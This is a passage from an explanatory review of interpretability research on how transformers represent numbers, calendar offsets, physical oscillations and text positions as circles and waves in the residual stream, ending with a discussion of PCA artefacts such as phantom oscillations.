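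Hu and colleagues tested this division by changing the strongest head's vectors. When they kept only the part for the last digit, the model usually got the last digit right, even when the answer as a whole was wrong. Removing that part often made the last digit wrong, and these errors accounted for nearly all the wrong answers. Similar tests supported the role of the magnitude part. The evidence was somewhat weaker for the third head.

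Removing the period-2 direction, which encodes whether $k$ is odd or even, had little effect. The researchers suggest that this is because parity is easy to guess, but the period-10 directions also determine parity, so the model may not have lost any information. These tests show an effect on the output, but only for averaged vectors in prompts without demonstrations, where the model has no other source for $k$.

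The results were similar in two smaller Llama models but only partly in Qwen-2.5-7B. Qwen's three best heads reached 29% accuracy, compared with 91% for the full few-shot prompt. One of these heads had the periodic pattern, while the other two behaved differently for values of $k$ from 1 to 10, 11 to 20 and 21 to 30. Hu and colleagues attribute this to tokenisation, because Qwen splits numbers into digits while Llama represents every number below 100 as a single token. So even among pretrained models, the way a head conveys $k$ may depend on how the model encodes numbers.

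### What each demonstration contributes

Hu and colleagues also calculated how much each earlier position added to the six-dimensional subspace at the final arrow. The largest contributions came from the answers in the demonstrations, such as the "8" in "3 → 8". These tokens received the most attention and carried the strongest signal.

The researchers then used a prompt in which each demonstration added a different number. The contribution from each answer best matched the vector for that demonstration's own difference, $y_i - x_i$. This implies that earlier layers compute these differences at the answer positions and that the heads in layers 13 and 15 then collect them.

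When all the demonstrations share one value of $k$, their contributions also depend on one another. Hu and colleagues measured how strongly the residual stream at each of the five answer positions pointed towards the vector for the correct $k$, then calculated the correlation between every pair of positions over 100 prompts. In the strongest head, the negative correlations summed to −2.01 and the positive ones to 0.27, averaged over all values of $k$. If the signal from one demonstration was unusually weak, the signals from others tended to be stronger. Hu and colleagues describe this as self-correction, with later demonstrations suppressing errors from earlier ones.

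The size of the effect is easier to judge from the variance of the total. If $S$ is the sum of the ten correlations and each signal has a variance of one, the variance of the five signals' sum is

$$5 + 2S$$

If the signals' errors were independent, the result would be 5. With $S = -2.01 + 0.27 = -1.74$, it is about 1.5, so the total is far more stable.

Attention in these models carries information only forward through the text, so any influence between demonstrations must run from earlier ones to later ones. But the negative correlations do not establish that the model corrects errors, because they would also appear if the model wrote a weaker signal at later answers whenever the first ones had already made $k$ clear. To distinguish these explanations, an experimenter could disturb the signal at one answer and check whether later signals shift in the opposite direction. The pattern of negative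 correlations was also absent from the weakest head in Llama-3.2-3B and from one of the three Qwen heads, where positive correlations dominated.

*How Few-Shot Examples Add Up*, a 2026 conference paper, supports the idea that demonstrations contribute roughly additive signals to the function vector. It also reports that the model gives more weight to demonstrations that reveal the task clearly. This weighting could not explain the pattern in the add-$k$ prompts, because every demonstration there determines $k$ equally well.

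A prompt can also change the meaning of addition. In off-by-one addition, the demonstrations add one to each ordinary sum, as in "1 + 1 = 3, 2 + 2 = 5". *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) traces the altered rule in Llama-3 8B to "function induction" heads in layers 23 and 26 and previous-token heads in layers 21, 22 and 24. These are all later than the heads that carry $k$ in the add-$k$ task. The information from the demonstrations may enter so late because the model can first compute the ordinary sum and then change it.

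### Learning modular arithmetic from scratch

Before the add-$k$ study, researchers had already found circular codes in small transformers that learn arithmetic rules in context. He, Doshi and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to grok*, trained models to predict $z$ in sequences of triples $(x, y, z)$ with

$$z = ax + by \bmod 29$$

where "mod 29" means the remainder after division by 29. The pair $(a, b)$ stays the same throughout a sequence but never appears in it, so the model has to infer the rule from the examples. There are 841 possible pairs. He and colleagues used some of them for training and tested the models on others.

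Models with six transformer blocks could solve new tasks only when training included at least 256 different tasks. With fewer, they could at best recognise a rule from training and apply it to new inputs. The smallest model that solved new tasks had two blocks. In the six-block model trained on 256 tasks, the ability appeared and then faded with further training, so the researchers had to stop training early to preserve it. They attribute the fading to competition between circuits that memorise and circuits that generalise. Gibson and colleagues later described a similar race between recall and inference.

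The circles in these models are suited to multiplication. Every number from 1 to 28 is a power of 27, modulo 29, so multiplying two numbers means adding their exponents modulo 28. For example, $27^2 = 4$ and $27^4 = 16$, so 4 times 16 is $27^6 = 6$. On a circle with 28 positions, 4 is at about 26°, 16 at 51° and 6 at 77°. The model can multiply by adding these angles, just as it can add 7 and 5 on the period-10 circle.

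In the two-block model, He and colleagues applied PCA to the combined outputs of one head in the first block for every pair $(x, y)$. The points formed small circles arranged around a larger one, with 0 in the centre. This pattern was the same for different tasks, so the model had learned it in training. A head in the second block attended to earlier examples. Its circles changed with the task and with the position in the sequence, so this head carried information from the prompt.

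The models' answers suggested two methods. Suppose the prompt contains the examples $(4, 21, 5)$ and $(2, 6, 19)$:

- In ratio matching, the model looks for an earlier example of which the new input is a multiple. The input $(8, 13)$ is twice $(4, 21)$ modulo 29, so the answer is twice 5, or 10.
- In modular regression, the model combines several examples. The input $(6, 27)$ is the sum of the two earlier inputs, so the answer is $5 + 19 = 24$.

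The two-block model relied on ratio matching even with many examples. Ratio matching alone would solve only about 65% of new inputs after 31 random examples, because some ratios would not have appeared yet. The four-block model switched to modular regression as the number of examples grew and became nearly perfect. The evidence for the circles is observational. They became less regular in models that failed on new tasks, but He and colleagues did not alter them to see whether the answers would change.

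Such a code is useful only if a number keeps the same meaning from one prompt to the next. *In-Context Algebra* (Todd, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2025) removed that condition by reassigning tokens to the elements of an algebraic group in every sequence, so the same token could mean different things in different sequences. The models still reached nearly perfect accuracy and generalised to new groups. They copied answers from equations with the inputs in reverse order, recognised the identity element, and ruled out answers by tracking which elements belonged to the group.

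### Base-10 addition on months, days and hours

Llama also uses its decimal code where another period would seem more natural. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found that Llama-3.1-8B answers "What month is six months after August?" by calculating $6 + 8 = 14$ and then converting 14 to February. The model does not rotate six steps around a circle of twelve months, although Park and colleagues' weekday experiment had already shown that its word vectors can form such calendar circles.

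Their prompts state the rule in words and contain no demonstrations, so the experiment tests what the model learned in pretraining. Each prompt gives the two numbers and indicates whether the answer is a month, a weekday or an hour. For offsets of at most one full cycle, the model answered 82% of month questions, 92% of weekday questions and 97% of hour questions correctly.

#### Swapping the ingredients

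Feucht and colleagues trained a search procedure to find small subspaces that each hold one input to the calculation, such as the starting month. To test a subspace, they copied its contents from one prompt to another. For example, copying the starting month from "six months after October" into "two months after April" should make the model answer "December", two months after October.

At the last position, just before the MLP in layer 18, such swaps worked for more than 90% of prompts in all three calendar tasks. After that MLP, they became much less effective and swaps of the whole answer began to work, so the MLP evidently combines the two inputs. But the researchers could not reliably find a circle of answer months or days at this position until layers 22 to 25, which is evidence against the model computing the answer by rotation around the calendar.

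They then swapped activations between calendar questions and ordinary sums. When they copied the relevant subspace from "6+8=" into a month question, the model tended to answer "February". When they copied the other way, from "six months after August" into a sum, the top answer was 14 or, strangely, 114 in more than 60% of cases. Month questions whose answer was March produced either 3 or 15 depending on the question, so at layer 18 the model still distinguished totals that lead to the same month.

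This also explains many of the model's mistakes. On month questions it got wrong, the swap revealed the right total 63% of the time. For example, it might calculate 30 for "twenty months after October" but fail to convert 30 to June. Accuracy was 100% when the total was 12 or less and 55% when it was higher, whereas a model that rotated around the year should do equally well in both cases.

#### Probes and neurons

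Feucht and colleagues trained linear probes on ordinary sums to predict the sine and cosine of the total at each period. The probes worked well at periods 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100, and the same directions showed circles with base-10 periods for months, weekdays and hours. When the researchers changed the angles along these directions to those of another total, the model's answers generally changed to the matching month or hour. They had to enlarge the circles tenfold, and the method still failed for some prompts. It is unclear whether the model relies on these exact directions, since Todd, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found in *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* that copying sharper circles into the model barely improved its month answers.

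The researchers also identified 28 neurons in the layer-18 MLP, about 0.2% of the total, that write strongly to the subspace for the sum. They set either these neurons or all the others in that MLP to zero:

| Task | Normal accuracy | Only the 28 neurons active | The 28 neurons set to zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 95% | 86% | 24% |
| Weekdays | 92% | 90% | 41% |
| Months | 81% | 78% | 37% |
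| Hours | 93% | 81% | 51% |

The calendar figures cover offsets of up to one cycle. The neurons fall into groups by period, and each group writes to the circle with that period. For "four hours after 18:00", the period-5 group produces a vector at roughly the angle for 2, because the answer, 22, leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 5. The other groups do the same for their periods, and the groups' outputs together identify 22.

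This MLP can compute the products needed to add angles. Each neuron multiplies two values, which it computes from the residual stream with separate sets of weights. In 17 of the 28 neurons, one value depended mainly on the starting hour and the other mainly on the offset. In the other 11, both values depended on a mix of the two inputs.

Two neurons distinguish odd totals from even ones. Setting only these two to zero moved probability from the correct month to its neighbours, as the error-correction idea predicts. Removing parity from $k$ had little effect in the add-$k$ study, but that experiment changed an input to the addition, while this one changed the result.

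The findings are least consistent for weekdays. The activations matched a numbering in which Monday is 5, but steering worked best with Saturday as 0, and Feucht and colleagues say they do not understand how the model numbers the days. They also did not study how the model converts a total into a month or a day.

#### How the prompt's k could enter the same calculation

The studies of add-$k$ prompts and calendar questions used closely related models, and their results suggest that both tasks share a calculation. In the calendar questions, the offset reaches the last position at layer 15, and the layer-18 MLP adds it to the starting value. In the add-$k$ task, heads in layers 13 and 15 carry $k$ to the last position. The demonstrations may therefore supply $k$ in the same form as the word "six" supplies an offset, with neurons learned in pretraining then doing the addition.

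Neither study tested whether the two tasks share the calculation. An experimenter could set the 28 neurons to zero during add-$k$ prompts, then check both the answers and the signal for $k$ that arrives at the final arrow. If the tasks share the calculation, the answers should become wrong while the signal stays intact. A stricter test would be to copy the offset subspace from a month question into an add-$k$ prompt, because the model should then add the offset from the question instead of the number that its demonstrations imply.

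## Oscillations along the text and across layers

The number codes in few-shot arithmetic oscillate as the number increases. Other oscillations in the residual stream may run along the text or across layers. The simplest way to produce an oscillation along the text is to give the model oscillating data. If a model tracks a weight bobbing on a spring, some part of its vectors should oscillate with the weight, whatever method it uses to predict the motion.

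### Predicting a weight on a spring

Kantamneni, Liu and Tegmark (2024), in *How Do Transformers "Do" Physics?*, trained 25 small transformers on the simple harmonic oscillator, the standard model of such a weight. Its position $x$ obeys

$$\ddot{x} + 2\gamma\dot{x} + \omega_0^2 x = 0$$

where $\dot{x}$ is the velocity, $\ddot{x}$ the acceleration, $\gamma$ the damping that makes the swings die away, and $\omega_0$ the natural frequency. The models received the position and velocity at equally spaced times, in sequences of 65 steps, and had to predict the next pair. The frequency and the time step $\Delta t$ varied between sequences and did not appear in the input, so the models had to infer their effect from the earlier points. Predictions improved as a sequence went on, even for frequencies outside the training range, which makes this a case of in-context learning.

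Most of the study covers undamped motion, where $\gamma = 0$ and the weight never stops swinging. One matrix then gives the next step exactly:

$$\begin{pmatrix} x_{n+1} \\ v_{n+1} \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} \cos\omega_0\Delta t & \frac{1}{\omega_0}\sin\omega_0\Delta t \\ -\omega_0\sin\omega_0\Delta t & \cos\omega_0\Delta t \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} x_n \\ v_n \end{pmatrix}$$

It turns the point $(\omega_0 x, v)$ through the angle $\omega_0\Delta t$, so the motion is a series of equal steps around a circle.

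This matrix is the exponential $e^{A\Delta t}$, where $A$ is the matrix that converts position and velocity into their rates of change. It equals the infinite series $I + A\Delta t + \tfrac12(A\Delta t)^2 + \dots$ A Taylor expansion approximates it by stopping after a few terms. A linear multistep method instead extrapolates from several earlier points and their rates of change. Both approximations work well only for short time steps. The table shows the position and velocity one step after a weight with $\omega_0 = 1$ starts from rest at position 1:

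| Time step | Exact | First-order Taylor | Third-order Taylor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | (0.995, −0.100) | (1, −0.1) | (0.995, −0.100) |
| Quarter of a period | (0, −1) | (1, −1.57) | (−0.23, −0.92) |
| Half a period | (−1, 0) | (1, −3.14) | (−3.93, 2.03) |

Kantamneni and colleagues used time steps of up to a full period, so a model that relied on such an approximation would often be badly wrong.

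#### Four criteria for the use of a method

To find out which method the models used, the researchers looked for the quantity that each method has to work out from the sequence. They call this quantity the method's intermediate. It is $e^{A\Delta t}$ for the matrix exponential, $A\Delta t$ for the multistep method, and a power of $A\Delta t$ for the Taylor expansion, where they tested the third power. They proposed four criteria:

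1. A probe can read the intermediate from the hidden states.
2. Models that encode the intermediate better also predict better.
3. The intermediate explains nearly all the variance in some hidden state.
4. Changing the intermediate in the hidden states changes the output as the method implies.

The first two criteria are correlational. Kantamneni and colleagues count the third as weak causal evidence, reasoning that a model is unlikely to devote so much of a vector to something it does not use. But Guda's results suggest that the directions with the most variance may have little direct effect on the output. Only the fourth involves an intervention.

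The published version, *How Do Transformers Model Physics?* (2024), gives these scores for undamped motion:

| Measure | Multistep | Taylor | Matrix exponential |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance of the intermediate that a probe recovers | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.84 |
| Correlation between encoding and performance | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.89 |
| Hidden-state variance that the intermediate explains | 0.42 | 0.53 | 0.78 |
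| Share of models that pass the intervention | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.72 |

For the intervention, the researchers replaced a hidden state with one reconstructed from the intermediate alone. With the exact matrix, 18 of the 25 models still predicted better than guessing. They also reconstructed states for a different time step or frequency to test whether the model would predict as if the data had that value. This again worked best with the exact matrix.

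Beating a guess is a low bar, but the exact matrix clearly does better than its two rivals. Their scores may even be by-products, because artificial hidden states that contained only the exact matrix gave the other two methods similar scores on the first and third criteria. The same reasoning could apply to the exact matrix if the models used a method that the researchers did not consider. For example, undamped motion satisfies

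$$x_{n+1} = 2\cos(\omega_0\Delta t)\,x_n - x_{n-1}$$

exactly, for any time step. A model that used this rule would need only $\cos\omega_0\Delta t$, which is also an entry of the matrix. Kantamneni and colleagues accept that the models may combine the matrix with other methods.

The results were much weaker for damped motion. No single intermediate explained more than 16% of the variance in a hidden state, and all three together explained less than a quarter. The researchers suggest that the models may have used another method. They also point out that a damped weight soon comes to rest, so a model can predict it without much precision.

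The data in this experiment oscillate along the text, but the matrix stays the same throughout a sequence. Like a task vector, it represents a fixed rule that the model infers from the context and applies to the current input. The representation of the rule therefore doesn't need to oscillate when the input does.

### Energy in a language model's forecasts

Song, Bae and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering Spontaneous Physics Representations in In-Context Learning*, gave a similar problem to Qwen3-14B, a pretrained language model. The prompt described three weights in a row, joined by two springs, and listed their positions over 32 to 512 time steps. The model then forecast the position of the third weight for another 32 steps, given the true positions of the other two at each step. Its forecasts were more accurate when the prompt included a longer history.

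At each forecast step, the researchers took the residual-stream vector at the separator just before the third weight's position and correlated each of its coordinates with physical quantities across steps. The samples therefore run along the text, one per time step.

Kinetic and potential energy oscillate along the text. A weight on a single spring moves fastest twice per cycle, so its kinetic energy rises and falls at twice the frequency of its position. The vectors' correlations with both kinds of energy were strongest in the middle layers, increased gradually with the length of the history, and were higher for successful forecasts than for failed ones. In failed forecasts, which typically collapsed to a nearly constant number, the vectors correlated more strongly with the third weight's position. Song and colleagues take this as a sign that the model encoded surface features of the data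 more than the physics, but they say it may be specific to this kind of failure.

Total energy is constant within each trajectory, so a coordinate that encodes it should not oscillate. A correlation with total energy is also harder to establish, because the researchers compared 20 successful and 20 failed trajectories, which gave only 20 different energies per group. Among thousands of coordinates, some will match 20 numbers closely by chance. Random numbers on the same scale gave much weaker correlations, but that comparison is fair only if the same random number was used throughout each trajectory.

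To estimate whether these coordinates affect the forecasts, Song and colleagues scored each one by multiplying its value by the sensitivity of the predicted digits to it. In the middle layers, groups of coordinates that correlated more strongly with energy tended to have higher scores, but only in successful forecasts. This is stronger evidence that the model uses the coordinates than correlation alone, but it does not come from an intervention. They did not try steering because they saw no clear way to construct a direction for a continuous physical quantity. They also examined coordinates one at a time, so rotating the residual stream could change the correlations without changing the model's behaviour.

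### The spiral in text position

Every text has positions, whatever it is about, so some variation along the text has nothing to do with content. Song and Zhong (2023), in *Uncovering hidden geometry in Transformers via disentangling position and context*, isolate this variation by averaging. They take the vectors $h_{c,t}$ from many texts $c$ and positions $t$ at one layer and write

$$h_{c,t} = \mu + \mathrm{pos}_t + \mathrm{ctx}_c + \mathrm{resid}_{c,t}$$

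Here $\mu$ is the mean of all the vectors. The positional part $\mathrm{pos}_t$ is the mean over all texts at position $t$, minus $\mu$. The context part $\mathrm{ctx}_c$ is the mean over all positions in text $c$, minus $\mu$. The remainder is the original vector minus these three terms.

Suppose one coordinate has the values 5 and 7 at the two positions of text A, and 1 and 7 in text B. The overall mean is 5. The positional part is −2 at the first position and 2 at the second, and the context part is 1 for A and −1 for B. At A's first position, the mean and these two parts add up to 4, but the true value is 5, so the remainder is 1. It is −1 at A's second position, and the signs are reversed in B. The coordinate increases more along B than along A, and only the remainder captures this difference.

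In GPT-2, BERT, BLOOM and Llama 2, the positional vectors traced a smooth curve, often a spiral, through about 8 to 13 dimensions, and the context vectors clustered by topic. The two sets of vectors were nearly at right angles in GPT-2, with an average cosine of about 0.05. The positional vectors were large in GPT-2 and much smaller in Llama 2, which does not add a position vector to the residual stream. Song and Zhong measured the waves by applying a cosine transform to the similarities between positional vectors. The ten lowest frequencies accounted for 99.7% of the total in GPT-2.

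They explain this concentration with a theorem. Let $G$ be the matrix of similarities between the $T$ positions, and let the columns of $F_k$ be the $k$ slowest cosine waves. For any order of smoothness $m$, there is a matrix $B$ such that

$$\frac{1}{T}\left\lVert G - F_k B\,(F_k B)^\top \right\rVert \le \frac{6}{(8k)^m}\,D_m$$

where $D_m$ is the largest $m$-th order difference between neighbouring entries of $G$, after extending the matrix by reflection. With $k = 10$ and $m = 2$, the factor in front of $D_m$ is about 0.001. If similarity changes gradually with position, a few slow waves are enough to describe it. The theorem doesn't depend on what the curve represents, so smoothness alone can account for the waves.

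Song and Zhong argue that the smooth curve helps attention stay local. If the positional part of a head's attention score is highest at the current position and changes gradually, nearby positions also receive high scores. In over 43% of GPT-2's heads, the positional part peaked at the current position for more than 80% of positions. Song and Zhong base this argument on the weights and average vectors, and did not intervene on the curve to test it.

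The pattern also appeared when the researchers gave BLOOM random tokens, where the slowest ten frequencies accounted for 95.6% of the total. Random tokens contain no task or pattern to learn, so the spiral is not a sign of in-context learning. The definition of $\mathrm{pos}_t$ supports the same conclusion. It is an average over texts, so it is the same for every prompt, and anything a model gradually learns from a particular prompt would appear in the remainder. Yan and colleagues similarly subtracted the average at each position before looking for task vectors. *Exploring Context Window of Large Language Models via Decomposed Positional Vectors* (2024) uses the same kind of averaging to separate position from meaning.

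### Ringing in character counts

A language model may also need to keep count as the text goes on. For example, predicting a line break in text with fixed-width lines requires counting the characters in the current line. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (2025), Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic averaged residual-stream vectors from the company's Claude 3.5 Haiku model for each character count and found that the averages lay along a curve that twists through about six dimensions.

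As two counts move apart along this curve, their similarity drops below zero, rises again and then falls, a pattern known as ringing. This happens because the model packs many counts into few dimensions. Giving every count its own direction at right angles to the others would remove the ringing but require one dimension per count.

A simplified version places the counts on a ring and keeps only the three slowest pairs of harmonics, which take up six dimensions. If the pairs have equal strength, two counts separated by an angle $\theta$ have the similarity

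$$\tfrac13\left(\cos\theta + \cos 2\theta + \cos 3\theta\right)$$

This is 1 at 0°, falls to −0.44 at about 75°, rises to 0.02 at about 128°, and falls again to −0.33 at 180°. Adding pairs makes neighbouring counts easier to tell apart, as shorter periods do in the number codes, but it also adds ripples, which a single pair would not produce.

The axis here is the character count, which rises along each line and resets at the next. Gurnee and colleagues also removed or changed the count information in these dimensions, which changed the model's predictions of line breaks. This is causal evidence that the model uses the curve.

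The task involves some in-context learning, because the model has to infer the line width from earlier lines. It then compares the current count with that width, using attention heads that align the two curves. But the model learned the curve for counts in pretraining, and the ringing comes from fitting many counts into a small space. Ringing would therefore occur even if the prompt contained no information about the line width.

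### Alternating steps in generated reasoning

Anderson (2026), in *The Geometry of Thought*, reports an oscillation in models that write out their reasoning before answering. Anderson tested Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct on mathematics, law, science and programming, and recorded the final-layer vector for each generated token. Anderson then measured coherence, the average cosine of the angle between successive changes in this vector. The work on straightening uses the same angle to measure curvature. Coherence is 1 for a straight path and −1 for a path that reverses at every step. It was between −0.40 and −0.42 for both models in all four subjects, or turns of about 114°. Anderson calls this a universal oscillation and suggests that it arises because attention and feedforward layers (MLPs) push the vector in opposing directions.

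The "steps" are successive tokens, often only parts of words, so the result doesn't mean that the model alternates between steps of an argument. The proposed explanation relies on attention and MLP blocks alternating from layer to layer, but the measurement compares different tokens at the final layer, where every vector already contains the output of all the blocks. Anderson did not test the explanation directly, for example by comparing what attention and MLP blocks add at the same token, or by removing some of their outputs and measuring coherence again.

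A negative coherence also does not establish regular back-and-forth movement, since unrelated vectors would give about −0.5. If the path alternated, each change should point in roughly the same direction as the change two tokens earlier. For unrelated vectors, the average cosine between those two changes would be zero.

The values hardly differed between subjects or model sizes, so there is no sign that the pattern depends on the task. The prompts also asked the models to reason step by step and did not test whether they could learn a new task from demonstrations. Even if the alternation is real, it looks like a general property of final-layer vectors in generated text.

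### From one layer to the next

In an oscillation across layers, one layer might move a token's vector in some direction, the next might move it back, and so on. *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* (2026) compares each layer's update with the vector already in the stream, which gives a rough idea of the usual pattern, for several model families on a relational reasoning task. The updates were nearly at right angles to the stream in the middle layers, and later became smaller and more aligned with it. This change was gradual, with no regular alternation between layers. But a cosine with the whole vector could miss an oscillation in a small subspace.

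#### Rotations in the Jacobian

Another approach is to ask what each layer does to a small change in its input. The Jacobian

$$J_\ell = \frac{\partial h_{\ell+1}}{\partial h_\ell}$$

is the matrix that converts a small change in the vector entering layer $\ell$ into the resulting change in the vector leaving it. Fernando and Guitchounts (2026), in *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream*, computed it for every layer of Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 3 7B and Gemma 4 E4B, using 1,000 samples from WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles.

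About 98% of the eigenvalues came in complex pairs $a \pm bi$. For each pair there is a plane in which the layer, in suitable coordinates, turns a change through an angle $\varphi$ and multiplies its size by $r$:

$$\tan\varphi = \frac{b}{a}, \qquad r = \sqrt{a^2 + b^2}$$

The eigenvalue pair $0.5 \pm 0.5i$ turns a vector in its plane by 45° and shrinks it to 71% of its length. The pair $1 \pm 0.01i$ turns it by only 0.6°, or about 18° if all 32 layers did the same. The number of complex pairs is therefore a poor measure of rotation. A large random matrix would also have about as many.

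A more informative measure compares the directions a layer responds to most strongly with the directions in which it produces its largest changes. It equals 1 if they coincide, as they do for a symmetric matrix, and about 0.016 if they are unrelated. In Llama, it rose from about 0.04 near the start of the network to 0.70 near the end. Fernando and Guitchounts describe this as a shift from layers that mainly rotate to layers that are nearly symmetric. With the residual connection subtracted, which passes the old vector on unchanged, the measure stayed below about 0.20 throughout, so the late layers look symmetric mainly because they change the vector less.

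Training produced part of this pattern. OLMo's middle layers scored 0.95 before training and 0.65 in the fully trained model. Rotation within individual layers would produce an oscillation across them only if successive layers kept turning a change in the same plane. Fernando and Guitchounts found that the main output directions of one layer overlapped with the main input directions of the next no more, or only slightly more, than expected by chance. This makes sustained rotation in one plane unlikely, at least for the most strongly amplified directions.

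They also multiplied the Jacobians together to track a change from the first layer to the last. In Llama, only about seven of the 4,096 dimensions effectively survived. To find the cause of this narrowing, they made the matrices' eigenvectors orthogonal while keeping the eigenvalues, and so the rotation angles, the same. The effective number of surviving dimensions rose from 7.1 to 45.4. This experiment on the linear approximation suggests that the narrowing does not come from the rotations alone.

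The inputs were ordinary encyclopedia text, so these results describe how the layers work in general. To connect them with in-context learning, researchers could compute the Jacobians at the last arrow of a few-shot prompt, then repeat this with shuffled demonstrations. If the same planes rotated only in the unshuffled prompts, that would be a reason to intervene on those planes.

Wavelets can detect a wave confined to part of a series, so they can be used to look for oscillations in the vectors themselves. *Post-Hoc Understanding of Metaphor Processing in Decoder-Only Language Models* (2026) applies them across layers to the same word in literal and metaphorical sentences. The method would transfer easily to few-shot prompts, but a model with 32 layers provides only 33 vectors per token, a short series for finding a repeated wave.

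### Is any oscillation specific to in-context learning?

A search in October 2026 found no report of a residual-stream oscillation that appears only when a transformer learns in context. The search could easily have missed one, because it used only three queries on one preprint server, relied mostly on excerpts, and did not cover blogs and forums, where interpretability researchers often publish early results.

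The closest result concerns waves over the tokens of a prompt. In *A Graph Signal Processing Perspective on Numerical Sequence Representations*, Bao, Qi and colleagues (2026) gave Llama-3.2-3B sequences of three-digit numbers that were constant, periodic (with periods from 2 to 64) or chaotic. At each layer, they treated the tokens as nodes of a graph and weighted the edge between two tokens by the attention between them. They then decomposed the hidden states into harmonics of this graph and calculated the fraction of the total energy in the higher-frequency half.

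In this study, a high frequency means that tokens with strong attention between them have different vectors, not that the vectors oscillate quickly along the text. For example, suppose a text alternates between two numbers, and each number attends only to earlier copies of itself. The vectors switch at every number, which is the fastest possible oscillation along the text. On the attention graph, however, connected tokens have identical vectors, so the same pattern has the lowest possible frequency.

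Simpler sequences gave smoother patterns on the graph, and the difference became clearer as the context grew. The trends were similar in other Llama models, Phi-4 and SmolLM3. These results fit the idea that the model gradually picks up the structure of the sequence. But simple sequences also repeat the same few tokens, and every occurrence of a token starts with the same embedding, so their hidden states might be smoother even if the model learned nothing about the order. Shuffling the numbers would separate the two explanations because it would keep the repetition but destroy the pattern. These measures are associated with numerical in-context learning, but that does not show that the smoothness helps the model predict.

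A more direct causal test comes from Mamba-3, a language model that is not a transformer. It carries a memory from token to token, and parts of this memory can rotate as the text goes on. *Understanding Mamba-3 Through Oscillatory Dynamics* (2026) reports that switching off the rotation in groups of neighbouring layers, in models with 1.5 billion parameters, substantially lowered accuracy on LAMBADA, where the model has to predict a passage's last word from all the text before it. Accuracy on a test of factual relations changed only modestly. The rotation therefore matters for using context, but LAMBADA does not test whether a model can learn a new task from its prompt. The designers also built the rotation into Mamba-3's memory, so the result does not suggest that transformers develop a similar oscillation in the residual stream.

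Few-shot prompts further complicate the search for such an oscillation. Each demonstration repeats the same template, such as a word, an arrow, another word and a comma. The vectors at the arrows will resemble one another, as will those at the commas, so many quantities will oscillate along the text with the period of the template, even if the demonstrations are nonsense.

A fair test could use two sets of prompts with identical words and templates, one with valid demonstrations and one with the answers shuffled. An oscillation specific to in-context learning should be stronger in the valid prompts and grow as the model's answers improve. The experimenter would then remove the vectors' components along the directions in which they oscillate and, as a control, remove equally large components along other directions. Removing the oscillating components should reduce accuracy more than the control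 does, mainly on valid prompts.

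## Separating real patterns from artefacts of the analysis

PCA can produce waves from data in which nothing oscillates. *Phantom oscillations in principal component analysis* (Shinn, 2023) showed that this happens with signals that change smoothly over time or space, and with copies of one signal that start at slightly different times. Residual-stream vectors also often change smoothly along the text, from layer to layer or as a number grows, so a wave in a PCA plot should be compared with what smoothness alone would produce.

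### Phantom oscillations

Take a path of vectors $h_1, \dots, h_n$, for example at successive text positions. PCA depends on the dot products between them, after subtracting the mean $\bar h$:

$$G_{st} = (h_s - \bar h)\cdot(h_t - \bar h)$$

Suppose that these dot products depend only on the distance between positions, so that $G_{st} = g(s-t)$, and that the last position joins up with the first. Applying $G$ to a wave then gives the same wave back, multiplied by a number:

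$$\sum_s g(s-t)\cos(\omega s) = \Big[\sum_m g(m)\cos(\omega m)\Big]\cos(\omega t)$$

This is because, as on the ten-word ring, averaging a wave over neighbours on both sides only rescales it. Every wave is therefore a principal component, and the number in brackets is its variance. On a smooth path, nearby vectors are similar and $g$ falls off slowly, so this variance is largest for the slowest waves.

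Park (2024), in *Physical meaning of principal component analysis for classical lattice systems*, relates principal components to Fourier waves for physical systems whose statistics are the same at every point of a grid. (This Park is a physicist, not the Park of the graph-tracing study.) A simple simulation by the blogger Konstantin (2012) shows the effect. It draws 50 random numbers, repeats each five times to make a staircase, and creates 1,000 copies that start at random points along it. The staircase has no periodic pattern, but PCA of the copies gives sine and cosine waves.

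*Why the simplest explanation isn't always the best* (Dyer and Kording, 2023), a commentary on Shinn's work, points out that very different datasets can have similar slow components. The same slow curve in two language models is therefore weak evidence that they share a mechanism.

Phantom oscillations can be recognised because each component has its own frequency, and the slower components account for more of the variance (Kitouni, Nolte and colleagues, 2024, *From Neurons to Neutrons*). In few-shot addition, Hu and colleagues found waves over the hidden number $k$ with periods from 2 to 50. On a smooth path through the 30 values of $k$, the first six components would have periods of about 60, 30, 20, 15, 12 and 10. Smoothness could therefore explain the two slowest waves they found, but a wave of period 2 would account for the least variance, so the code for the last digit must have another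 origin.

Kitouni and colleagues faced the same question about a small network that predicts properties of atomic nuclei. Its vectors for the number of protons form a helix in the first three components. The network kept most of its accuracy when it ran on only a few leading components, so those directions carry useful information. But a phantom wave could give the same result, since it also lies in high-variance directions. In a more specific test, they fitted a helix to the vectors, changed its shape and watched the predictions. Stretching the helix along its axis shifted the predicted binding energies by a constant amount, while widening it made the curves in the predictions sharper.

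### Small shifts in time

Timing differences produce a related artefact. In *Demixed principal component analysis of population activity in higher cortical areas*, Kobak, Brendel and colleagues (2014) analysed recordings from 832 neurons in monkeys that compared two vibrations. One component followed the animal's decision, and the next two resembled that component's first and second time derivatives.

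Kobak and colleagues think these extra components are probably artefacts. They had pooled neurons from different recording sessions, in which responses began at slightly different moments. Suppose that every neuron follows one signal $z(t)$ with strength $a_i$ and a small shift $\tau_i$. Its activity is then

$$a_i\, z(t + \tau_i) \approx a_i\, z(t) + a_i \tau_i\, z'(t)$$

The first term has the same shape in every neuron, while the second has the shape of the derivative and varies in size from neuron to neuron, so PCA finds a separate component for it. If $z$ is a single bump, $z'$ rises and then dips, and the next correction, $z''$, has three lobes. Together they look like waves of increasing frequency, though the signal rose and fell only once. The $z'$ component can be fairly large. For a bell-shaped bump of width $\sigma$ and shifts with a standard deviation of $\sigma/2$, it has roughly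 an eighth of the main component's variance.

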